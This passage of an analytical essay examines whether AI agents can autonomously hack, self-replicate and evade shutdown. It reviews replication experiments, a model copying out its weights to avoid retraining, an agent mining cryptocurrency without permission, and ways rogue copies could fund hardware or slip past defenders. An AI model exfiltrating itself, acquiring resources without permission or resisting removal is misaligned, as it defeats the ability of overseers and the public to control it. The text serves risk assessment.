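*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also states that the small Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of cooperative runs. The comparison is loose because Qwen used a different scaffold, handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory and had to move its own, smaller weights, whereas GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and installed a much larger model. GPT-5.4 also succeeded in only 12 of 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.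 The result is still important because a model that runs on a single data-centre processor completed the whole sequence 16 times.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another. In their main set-up, they saved each successful copy and used it as the starting point for repeated attacks on a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of cooperative runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. Given the 19% rate at the first stage, the chance of three successes in a row without retries would be about one in a thousand.

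In a separate demonstration, researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the Canadian server. The agent broke into the American server and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next one to the Indian server. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue.

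They report a single completed chain, which shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. The researchers had also prepared every target server. Each had a suitable processor, a known flaw and a name that the agent already knew, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company might use. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that finding such servers in the wild is probably the main bottleneck, but the researchers did not test this step. Jamieson O'Reilly's criticism of soft test environments therefore applies more to the hacking than to the copying.

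Some agents worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they started on. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, and the prompt had not suggested it.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a more varied network for much longer in their June 2026 preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine it encounters. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and connected devices such as printers. They had given each machine a common real-world weakness.

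On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The preprint gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The longest chain had seven generations of copies, and the average was about five. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those flaws.

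When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model's weights there. On weaker machines it installed only its scaffold, which sent requests back to one of the machines running the model. In a population like this, most copies could depend on a few well-equipped machines, but none would depend on a company's hosted model.

Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models. They think these models reason well enough to plan an attack but lack detailed technical knowledge, and that a good scaffold can supply that knowledge. Their results support this, but other researchers can't yet check the argument properly. The preprint leaves out important details of the scaffold, and access to the code is restricted, because the details and the code could help criminals. The work was also still under peer review when the team released it.

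The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding its activity. Its success rate therefore measures how well it spreads through a vulnerable network without concealment.

### Small models on household devices

Data-centre processors are still scarcer than ordinary electronics, so Anthropic examined whether models could replicate without them. On 12 October 2026 it published a study of small models on internet-connected devices that often have poor security, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

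One experiment tested whether 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, could together run a useful model. Researchers bought and connected the boxes themselves, then split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 25 billion parameters, across them. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that the boxes ran the model successfully. The experiment tested only computing power, and the model did not break into anything.

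Another experiment tested whether a small model could adapt to unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B ran on eight of nine types, according to TechRadar, including small hobbyist computers, Macs and gaming graphics cards. This removes one advantage defenders have against ordinary worms, which programmers usually have to write for particular kinds of machine.

Anthropic tested replication separately and found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the entire sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in a test that the researchers had simplified by removing some of the security steps. GLM-5.2 is the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

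The two main results therefore concern different models. The model that ran on the television boxes belongs to the class that struggled to replicate from start to finish, while the models that finished were more capable. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* also reports Anthropic's caveat that its experiments had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The claim that televisions can already host self-replicating AI combines results that the researchers obtained separately.

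Anthropic expects that gap to close soon, estimating that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times adds that small replicators that carry their own weights would follow soon after, which suggests that the first ones would rely on a model running elsewhere. According to TechRadar, an agent could do this by stealing people's credentials for commercial AI services. A provider could still cut off such an agent, so the argument that safeguards stop working depends more on when replicators can carry their own weights.

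The forecast extends a trend that the last steps may not follow. The simplified test left out some of the security that a replicating model would have to overcome, and progress on the steps it did include gives little indication of how long overcoming that security would take. But Palisade's results show that a model family can go from rarely completing a sequence to usually completing it in a few months. A forecast of months could therefore be right, though there is little evidence for its exact date.

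### Attempts without an instruction to replicate

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the agent to spread or built it to do so. Research on whether models would replicate unprompted is more mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The effect was large, but the researchers had designed the situation to produce it.

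*Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested models in more ordinary working conditions. Over half tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to software for managing a cluster of servers. This is weaker evidence that the models were trying to escape, because an agent in that position may be starting more copies to handle its work, as a human administrator would.

Live Science reports a case closer to real use. In December 2025, scientists linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Obtaining money or computing power is one part of ARA, but the account does not mention the agent copying itself. Transformer notes that, by the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

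### The steps that each study tested

The table below compares what the researchers supplied with what the agents had to do themselves. "Surviving defenders" means keeping copies running while people try to find and remove them.

| Study | Obtaining weights | Obtaining computing power and money | Copying | Surviving defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Not tested | Bitcoin wallet task; cloud account supplied | Installing another model; writing a new agent | Restarting with the machine only |
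| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Supplied | Supplied | Complete copy, on the same machine in the counted trials | One staged shutdown |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Supplied | Supplied after login with given credentials | Complete copy in a separate container | One test of resisting shutdown |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Theft under several levels of security | Renting servers, passing identity checks, raising money | Separate tasks, including copies that copy | Separate, simplified tasks |
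| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026 | Supplied, though some agents downloaded them | Breaking into prepared servers; no money needed | Complete copies, in chains of up to three | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Open weights supplied | Breaking into machines with planted weaknesses; no money needed | Full copies on suitable machines, scaffold only on others | No attempt to hide |
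| Anthropic, 2026, as reported by The Straits Times | Open-weight models | Finding and entering devices, with some security removed | Complete in the simplified test | No test reported |

Replication experiments have produced the most complete results on copying and the fewest on surviving defenders. Only the early tasks and RepliBench involve money, because agents that take over other people's machines do not need to pay for them. None of these experiments required one agent to earn money, spend it on hardware, install its own weights there and keep the copy running against active opposition, so ARA as Kinniment and colleagues defined it remains untested as a whole.

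### One line or several partial abilities

The results fit a series of partial abilities better than a single threshold, though a particular test can still show a sudden change. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* divides each run into eight milestones, from finding the website to getting an answer from the new model. Claude Opus 4 completed the hacking in all 36 of its runs, gaining full control of the target each time, but produced only two working copies.

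Opus 4.5 started the new model in 26 of 37 cooperative runs, but the model answered in only six. Three months later, Opus 4.6 started the model in 34 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29. The average success rate across all eight milestones rose only from about 84% to 95%, but the rate for the complete sequence rose from 16% to 81%, mostly because Opus 4.6 was much better at the final step.

A developer tracking the average score would have seen steady improvement, while one tracking only complete copies would have seen the same models cross a threshold between November and February. When a test scores abilities separately, a high average can hide the one missing step that prevents a complete copy. Tests of the whole task may give little warning before a model can do that step.

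A developer also has to choose what success rate counts as crossing the threshold. An agent that succeeds in 6% of attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, which might be enough on a network without defenders. If a single failure would expose the agent, even an 81% success rate might not keep a population going for long.

Researchers can therefore measure the threshold once they specify what the agent starts with, what it must do and how often it must succeed. If the agent is given the weights and a prepared machine, several open-weight models had crossed the threshold by early 2025. If it also has to break into a weakly defended server, some had crossed it by May 2026. These experiments do not show any model meeting the full definition of ARA, and they cannot show how close the best models are, because nobody included the hardest steps in a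 complete run.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped using replication as a trigger. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic reduced it in 2024 to a checkpoint that did not require stricter safeguards, then removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI reclassified it as a research subject, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. The difficulty of defining a single threshold for replication may be a good reason to drop it, but not to stop testing the separate steps.

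The most useful result for planning precautions may be which step a model still fails, and whether a person could do it instead. A model that fails RepliBench's identity check is much closer to replicating with an accomplice than by itself. If a developer treats a model as safe because it lacks an ability, that ability should be one that a human helper could not easily provide, such as evading a competent security team for months.

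## Whether self-sustaining copies could be shut down

No published replication experiment has tested whether people seriously trying to remove running copies could succeed. Claims about the outcome rely on arithmetic, the history of ordinary malicious software, and emergency plans that nobody has carried out. They also depend on what people mean by an "irreversible" escape.

### Three meanings of irreversible

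Some people who say self-sustaining copies could not be shut down mean that no single party could stop them. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and nobody else has an equivalent power. This is true of any population of copies running on several companies' machines. No single party can stop counterfeit money either, but many banks, shops and police forces keep it at a tolerable level without anyone being in charge of all of them.

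Some people call replication irreversible because stopping the copies would cause more disruption than society would accept. Turning off every data centre for a month would stop nearly everything running in them, but no government would cut off hospitals and banks to stop AI systems that commit petty fraud. This kind of irreversibility depends on circumstances, because the same government might accept much more disruption after the copies had caused a week of blackouts.

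The word can also mean that nobody could ever find every copy, which would be true if a single copy sat on a hard disk in a cupboard. Segerie's point of no return relies heavily on this meaning. But the world might be reasonably safe even if a few copies always survived, just as plague still circulates among wild rodents but kills few people.

Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, for example, states that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, so "every copy must be disabled". It is fair to infer from the experiments that there is no single point of control, but defenders must disable every copy only if they want to eradicate the population. To limit the damage, they need to disable copies faster than new ones appear.

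### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody interferes. It then grows each day by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of 2. If defenders then shut down a share *r* of the copies each day, *N* copies today become *N* × 1.26 × (1 − *r*) tomorrow. The population shrinks when 1.26 × (1 − *r*) is less than 1, so defenders must remove more than about 21% of the copies every day to shrink it. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

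| Share removed each day | Daily change in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +26% | Doubles every 3 days |
| 10% | +13% | Doubles every 5.5 days |
| 20% | +0.8% | Doubles every 88 days |
| 25% | −5.5% | Falls below one copy in about 122 days |
| 30% | −12% | Falls below one copy in about 55 days |
| 50% | −37% | Falls below one copy in about 15 days |

Small changes near the break-even point have large effects. At 20% the population is still growing, very slowly, while at 25% it is gone in about four months. (These are averages, and the date on which the last copy disappeared would depend partly on luck.)

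The starting number seems to matter little if defenders can remove a fixed share of the copies each day, but it could matter much more if they can remove only a fixed number. At a removal rate of 30% a day, a million copies would take 110 days to fall below one, only twice as long as 1,000 copies. But that rate means shutting down about 380 copies on the first day when starting from 1,000, and about 380,000 when starting from a million. Real defenders have limited staff, and much of their work may involve telephoning a hosting company or waiting for a court order. Suppose they can remove at most 300 copies a day. They would gradually eliminate a population of 1,000, which would otherwise grow by about 260 a day, but not one of 1,200, which would grow by about 310. Left alone, the smaller population would pass 1,200 within a day, so starting a day late could decide the outcome.

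The doubling time of three days is only an assumption. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a chain of servers in which making three new copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy could keep finding new servers at that pace, defenders would have to remove half the population every 54 minutes to keep it from growing. Outside a prepared test, however, most agents would take much longer to find suitable servers.

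Anthropic expects replicators on weak hardware to be slow. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (Korea Times, 2026) reports the company's view that a worm on such devices could take days to complete parts of the replication process. The worm could still spread if each hijacked device infected enough others, though more slowly than some conventional malware. If the number of infected devices doubled every two weeks, defenders could stop the growth by removing about 5% of them each day. Slow replicators are therefore easier to contain, if someone notices them and has the authority to act.

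### Copies that defenders cannot reach

The calculation so far assumes that all copies are equally easy to remove. Suppose instead that 900 copies are on well-run cloud services, where defenders remove 40% a day, and 100 are with hosts that respond slowly to complaints, where defenders remove 10% a day. The average removal rate on the first day is 37%, well above the break-even rate. After a week, the total has fallen to about 370.

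But the copies with the slow hosts kept growing by 13% a day. By day 19 the total is above 1,000 again, and nearly all the copies are with the slow hosts. Defenders who watched only the total would have thought for a week that they were winning. The same thing would happen if authorities in some countries refused to cooperate. Defenders therefore need to exceed the break-even rate everywhere copies can multiply, or stop the copies there from spreading elsewhere.

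Dormant copies could restart the population after defenders have shut down the running ones. Suppose ten of the original 1,000 copies are files on disks that defenders can't reach, each with a small program that will start it at some unpredictable time. Defenders who remove 30% of the running copies each day reduce the number running to below one in about 55 days, as before. If they then disband and one dormant copy starts, it grows to about 1,000 copies within a month.

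If the defenders keep removing copies, the same event does little damage. At a removal rate of 30%, a restarted copy and its successors would run for a combined eight or nine days, on average, before defenders had removed them all. Ten restarts would produce about 85 days of running time, compared with roughly 8,500 days from the original 1,000 copies.

Containing self-sustaining copies is easier than eradicating them. A running copy gives defenders something to detect, because it sends traffic, uses electricity and has to get its computing power from somebody. A dormant copy does none of this, so defenders cannot prove that they have found the last one. They would have to continue containment for as long as dormant copies remained or people could still download the weights and start again. With a popular open-weight model, that could mean indefinitely.

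### The record of worms and botnets

Ordinary malware provides the closest historical evidence. Much of it forms botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals use to send spam, commit fraud or overwhelm websites with traffic. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes two takedowns that had rather different results.

Google told an American court in July 2025 that it had dismantled a botnet of Android television devices, which its operators used to generate fake clicks on advertisements. The network had grown from 74,000 devices in 2023 to more than 10 million. It had doubled about seven times in roughly two years, or once every three to four months. At that rate, removing an additional 1% of the devices each day would have reversed the growth. The botnet seems to have grown so large because no one opposed it effectively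 for so long.

In the other case, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service led an investigation into a botnet that had knocked the social media site X offline. Federal prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man in August 2025. Soon after the authorities acted, security specialists saw up to 95,000 of the hijacked machines join new campaigns. According to a Google engineer, criminals raced to seize the machines, and one rival botnet, Aisuru, took more than a quarter of them.

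The authorities had removed the operator but left the machines as vulnerable as before. Similarly, if defenders deleted an AI copy without repairing the flaw that let it in, another copy could get in the same afternoon. A removal rate should therefore count only removals that last.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of machines, which regularly contacted a changing list of internet addresses for instructions. In 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names jointly took control of those addresses. This prevented the worm's makers from using most of the infected machines, and they eventually abandoned it. Even so, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, a 2015 study of the clean-up, that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

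Even if Conficker had started on ten million machines, falling to one million over six years would mean an average decline of only about 0.1% a day. Asghari and colleagues found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Conficker was not eradicated in those six years, but defenders contained it well enough that most people forgot about it.

These cases support both sides. People can greatly reduce the harm from millions of infected machines without finding them all, and one company or a voluntary alliance can sometimes achieve most of that reduction. But success often came late. Jacobs also reports that Nokia had identified another network, ResHydra, with an estimated tens of millions of compromised machines, so defenders evidently do not remove every large botnet they know about.

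### How AI copies differ from ordinary malware

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, presents the threat as less novel than it seems. This is true of the hijacked devices, which criminals have exploited for years, but the program running on them would be new. Some of its differences from ordinary malware help defenders, while others do not.

The size of a self-sustaining copy helps defenders. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes experiments in which each copy that carried its own weights needed one or two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Far fewer machines meet that requirement than could run the Conficker worm, and their owners have more reason to notice if somebody else is using them. Transferring such large files also gives defenders a chance to interrupt a copy before it starts running. Partly for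 such reasons, Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that he was more worried in the near term about criminals using AI agents to speed up their existing operations.

A model can run across several weak machines instead of one powerful one, as in Anthropic's experiment with 15 television boxes, but this makes the copy more fragile. An owner who didn't know the copy existed could interrupt it by unplugging a box. If each box had a 2% chance of going offline on any given day, at least one of the 15 would do so on about 26% of days. The copy would then have to find a replacement or stop, unless it had kept some boxes in reserve.

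The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. Defenders who found the few machines running its model could stop many scaffold-only copies at once, at least until the worm set up the model elsewhere.

Other differences favour the copies. Machines infected with Conficker needed orders from the worm's makers, so defenders could disable the botnet by taking over the addresses that sent those orders. An AI agent that carries its own weights can work out what to do next without contacting anybody. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that each completed copy had no external dependencies. Taking over addresses, the tactic that worked best against Conficker, would therefore accomplish very little against such copies.

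AI agents can also respond to defences much faster than most criminals can. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a botnet that firewalls and antivirus programs began blocking in March 2026. The criminal's AI agent moved the botnet's control system to a new server and fixed the resulting faults in six minutes. The botnet had only eight victims' computers, and a person had told the agent to make the move, but the speed is still relevant to any plan that relies on blocking copies one method at a time.

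The earlier calculation changes if the copies adapt to avoid detection. Suppose defenders start by removing 30% of copies a day, but this rate falls by one percentage point each day as the copies become harder to detect. A population of 1,000 would shrink to about 530 after ten days and then begin to grow again. A plan that worked at first could therefore fail by the third week, even if nobody made an obvious mistake.

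Defenders can also adapt. Copies of the same model are likely to behave similarly, so a method that catches one may catch thousands. Such a method would catch fewer if the copies became more varied by modifying their own weights or switching to other published models. Defenders may also have access to better models than the copies do. Nobody has tested whether the copies or the defenders would improve faster.

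### Hidden clusters and the missing off switch

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes made the influential argument that rogue agents could spread across many hidden clusters of processors, and that shutting these down would be impractical for the authorities. METR gave replication-specific evaluations lower priority at the same time, so it evidently did not think that difficulty of shutdown alone justified prioritising them.

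Shutting down the copies would be difficult mainly because of the amount of work. Suppose there were 1,000 clusters, each with its own accounts and suppliers, and a team of five investigators needed a month to trace and seize one. Shutting them all down would take 5,000 person-months, or ten months for a staff of 500. If the agents could set up more than 100 clusters a month, those investigators would never finish. A government could hire more people, but it would have to believe the agents were dangerous enough to justify the cost.

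This is a good argument against relying on ordinary police work, but a weaker argument that nobody could limit the population. Every cluster needs electricity, processors, an internet connection and some source of income, and each of these gives investigators another way to find it. The argument also assumes that the agents have become rich and organised enough to build many clusters. If defenders act while there are only ten clusters, the same staff could shut them down in a few days.

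In October 2026, Anthropic said it expected defenders would struggle to stop a replicator on household devices because it would have "no centralized point to shut off", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The Korea Times adds that Anthropic thought such a network might resist takedown attempts and break into data centres to grow faster. Anthropic's experiments had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres.

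The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that AI might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet in six to twelve months. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports his estimate that a botnet could cause billions of dollars in damage. A botnet could do that much damage without controlling the internet or being impossible to remove.

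Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He thought Anthropic's post was an interesting technical paper with some "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned. He said that a worm could improvise ways to hijack unfamiliar devices, and that there might be no single place to shut it down if it didn't depend on a central service.

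Martin and Li could both be right. The network lacks a central switch by design, whatever its size. Defenders would therefore have to work on many devices at once, but this doesn't determine how many they could clean in a day. Household devices are difficult because their owners often don't know how to update them, and the manufacturer may have stopped providing updates or gone out of business. Internet service providers could disconnect infected homes, but they would be cutting off paying customers who had done nothing wrong.

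Anthropic advised strengthening systems to make it harder for such agents to spread, The Straits Times reports. This is sensible preparation for replicators that society may never entirely remove, because it works even when nobody knows where the copies are. If stronger systems halved the copies' daily growth from 26% to 13%, defenders could keep the number of copies steady by removing about 12% a day instead of 21%.

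The obstacle to shutting down a copy that rents its hardware is detecting it. The cloud company could stop the machine within seconds if it knew what was running on it. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Boston 25 News that an AI system could arrange to run on a cloud company's processors, either by paying the bill itself or without the knowledge of the people paying. "They can't unplug you," he said, which is true of the developer but not of the cloud company.

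### Identity checks and chip tracking

Cloud companies could make copies easier to detect by checking who their customers are. These checks would mostly slow the creation of new copies, since companies can refuse unknown customers before providing a machine. If agents could get computing power only by renting it, and checks blocked half of their attempts, the break-even removal rate would again fall from 21% to about 12%. The records would also help investigators, because an identity used to open one suspicious account might have been used to open others.

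Governments and researchers have proposed such checks for other reasons. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly to prevent foreigners from using American servers for cyberattacks. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended checks on customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models.

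Neither proposal is well suited to replicating agents. A rule about foreign customers does not cover an agent that uses an American identity, and American rules do not bind a foreign company that operates entirely abroad. A scheme for customers who train frontier models would miss an agent that rents one or two processors at a time. Lowering the limit would cover the agent, but also students, small companies and anyone else who rents a processor for an afternoon. They would have to hand over identity documents, and small hosting companies would have to pay for checks that larger competitors could more easily afford.

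Identity checks also verify a person or company only at sign-up. An accomplice with a genuine passport could pass the check and then let an agent use the account, or an agent might avoid the check by stealing an existing customer's password. RepliBench found that models in 2025 could not pass a simple bank-style identity check, but the AI Security Institute expected them to improve. Hosting companies would therefore need to look for unusual activity after sign-up, although many legitimate customers also run AI agents all day.

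*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments keep track of where high-end AI chips are. This would cover hardware that an agent bought through a front company, which a cloud company's identity checks would miss. It would be most effective against large clusters, because a register would show where many of the chips had gone. But it would have little effect on a copy that used somebody else's registered processor without permission, or on models small enough to run on gaming computers and televisions. Governments would also have trouble accounting for chips already sold.

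The measures therefore work best against the most capable models, which need scarce hardware and would probably be the most dangerous outside anyone's control. The smallest replicators would be much harder to exclude, and defenders would have to rely more on repairing vulnerable devices.

### Emergency measures with global reach

If ordinary controls failed against a very dangerous population of copies, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examines three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. The report covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. The imagined opponent is an AI system that threatens humanity or the survival of the government, a far more extreme case than a few thousand copies committing fraud.

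The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that might damage computers and power lines on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong enough pulse would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

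Even a nuclear electromagnetic pulse might not destroy the copies. A windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war, and the damage to electricity supplies might harm humans more than the AI system. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse may not be a viable option.

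Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult, because the network has no central switch either. Vermeer considers several ways to do it:

- **Stop the routing.** Networks tell one another which routes data can take. If the largest providers all withdrew their routes, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
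- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once saved records had expired. An AI system could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Disconnect the cables.** More than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry international traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and smaller connections would still work.

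Each method could slow the copies' spread or make it harder for them to coordinate, but would leave existing copies running. Vermeer points out that people would then have to find and remove them without using the internet themselves. If a shutdown stopped all copying and defenders could still remove 10% of the remaining copies each day, a population of 1,000 would take about 66 days to fall below one. Few societies could tolerate two months without the internet, and if they reconnected early, the surviving copies could spread again.

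Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Others would find and delete its copies. This second group would have a major advantage because governments could give them entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal or buy its hardware.

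Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter program that had to wait for human approval might be too slow, while one with enough autonomy to succeed might itself be hard to control. Even a successful one would have to break into millions of private computers, and a mistake could damage them. The proposal also risks creating a second self-replicating population to deal with the first.

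Vermeer's pessimism applies to sudden, global action by one country. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more limited measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and acknowledges that these would probably be better when defenders know where the copies are. The paper is therefore little evidence of whether hosting companies could contain a small, weak population of copies. It does show that governments have no reliable last resort if earlier efforts fail, which is a good reason to plan those efforts in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) addresses that planning.

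Planning matters partly because identifying the attacker can take so long. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until the second round, set about a week later. Finding out who was responsible was one of their main needs, because they could not decide how to deal with other countries until they knew. A population of copies that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week. It grows eightfold in nine days, which is how long it took to trace the real attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents.

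## Whether self-sustaining copies could grow numerous enough to matter

Starting from one, copies that doubled every three days would number more than a thousand after a month and more than a million after two, but only if every new copy had hardware to run on. That hardware already has owners, and much of it serves paying customers. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined whether a shortage of money or processors would stop such a population while it was still small.

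### From an escape to a large population

Their account starts when someone publishes or steals the weights of a capable model, or the model exfiltrates them itself. Agents built on the model then run with nobody in control. They earn money, spend it on processors to run more agents, and spread these across hidden clusters to make a shutdown impractical. Eventually there are enough agents to cause serious harm.

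The model must be able to work unaided for a long time. Grey and Segerie put the requirement at tasks that take weeks, and noted that GPT-5 had even odds of completing software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That comparison is more than a year old. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a figure of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the figure kept doubling every four months, it would reach 64 hours, or eight working days, in eight months. Models that anybody can download would probably reach that level later.

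*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents on purpose.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes consider how agents could earn income through business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or senior colleague and persuades an employee to transfer money. They estimate that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They suggest that agents could get hardware by using shell companies to get round basic identity checks, or by buying gaming processors from shops.

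They found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. This does not show that such growth is likely, because a plan with no insurmountable obstacle can still usually fail. They also disagreed about whether agents barely capable of replicating would ever reach the AI computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

### What fraud would pay for

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2025. Five percent of that is $150 million, enough to rent about 8,600 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, or $17,520 each. At the same 5% share, METR's "hundreds of millions" implies a market of at least $4 billion, which is plausible because the FBI counts only the crimes reported to it.

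However, the $2 price is out of date. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), a Russian news report, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* uses a different data provider and reports a smaller rise of 35% for the year. Customers who rent by the hour without a long contract may pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

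| Price per H100-hour | H100s that $150 million a year rents | Yearly cost of 10,000 H100s | Share of the $3 billion needed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (original assumption) | 8,600 | $175 million | 5.8% |
| $3 (approximate market rate, August 2026) | 5,700 | $263 million | 8.8% |
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | 3,800 | $394 million | 13% |

5% of the recorded market almost pays for 10,000 H100s at the original price, but for fewer than 4,000 at Nebius's price. The real number could be lower still, because criminals don't keep everything their victims lose. Banks claw back some transfers, and launderers take a cut of the rest.

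Customers who can commit to a long lease can rent hardware more cheaply. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese provider's quote of 14.58 yuan per processor-hour, roughly $2, on a five-year lease. But a provider signing such a long lease will probably want to know who its customer is.

The number of copies this hardware could hold depends on the model. Palisade's copies each needed one or two 80-gigabyte processors, so 5,700 H100s could hold between 2,850 and 5,700 of them. GLM-5.2 is much larger, with 744 billion parameters and a size of over a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It would need at least 13 H100s to fit in memory, so the 5,700 could hold at most about 440 copies. However, each copy could direct many agents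 at once, because a server can process requests in batches.

### The copies' hardware and the developers'

The largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, 946 megawatts could run about 675,000 of them. The 5,700 H100s that the fraud money rents at $3 an hour would be less than 1% of this one site's capacity, and even 10,000 would be about 1.5%. The copies' share of the site's computing power would be smaller still, because Colossus 2 uses newer processors that do more work for the same electricity.

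Whether the copies have enough hardware to matter depends on how they would become dangerous. Less than 1% of a data centre is far too little to train a model that could compete with xAI's, but it is plenty for writing fraudulent emails.

### Hardware the copies do not pay for

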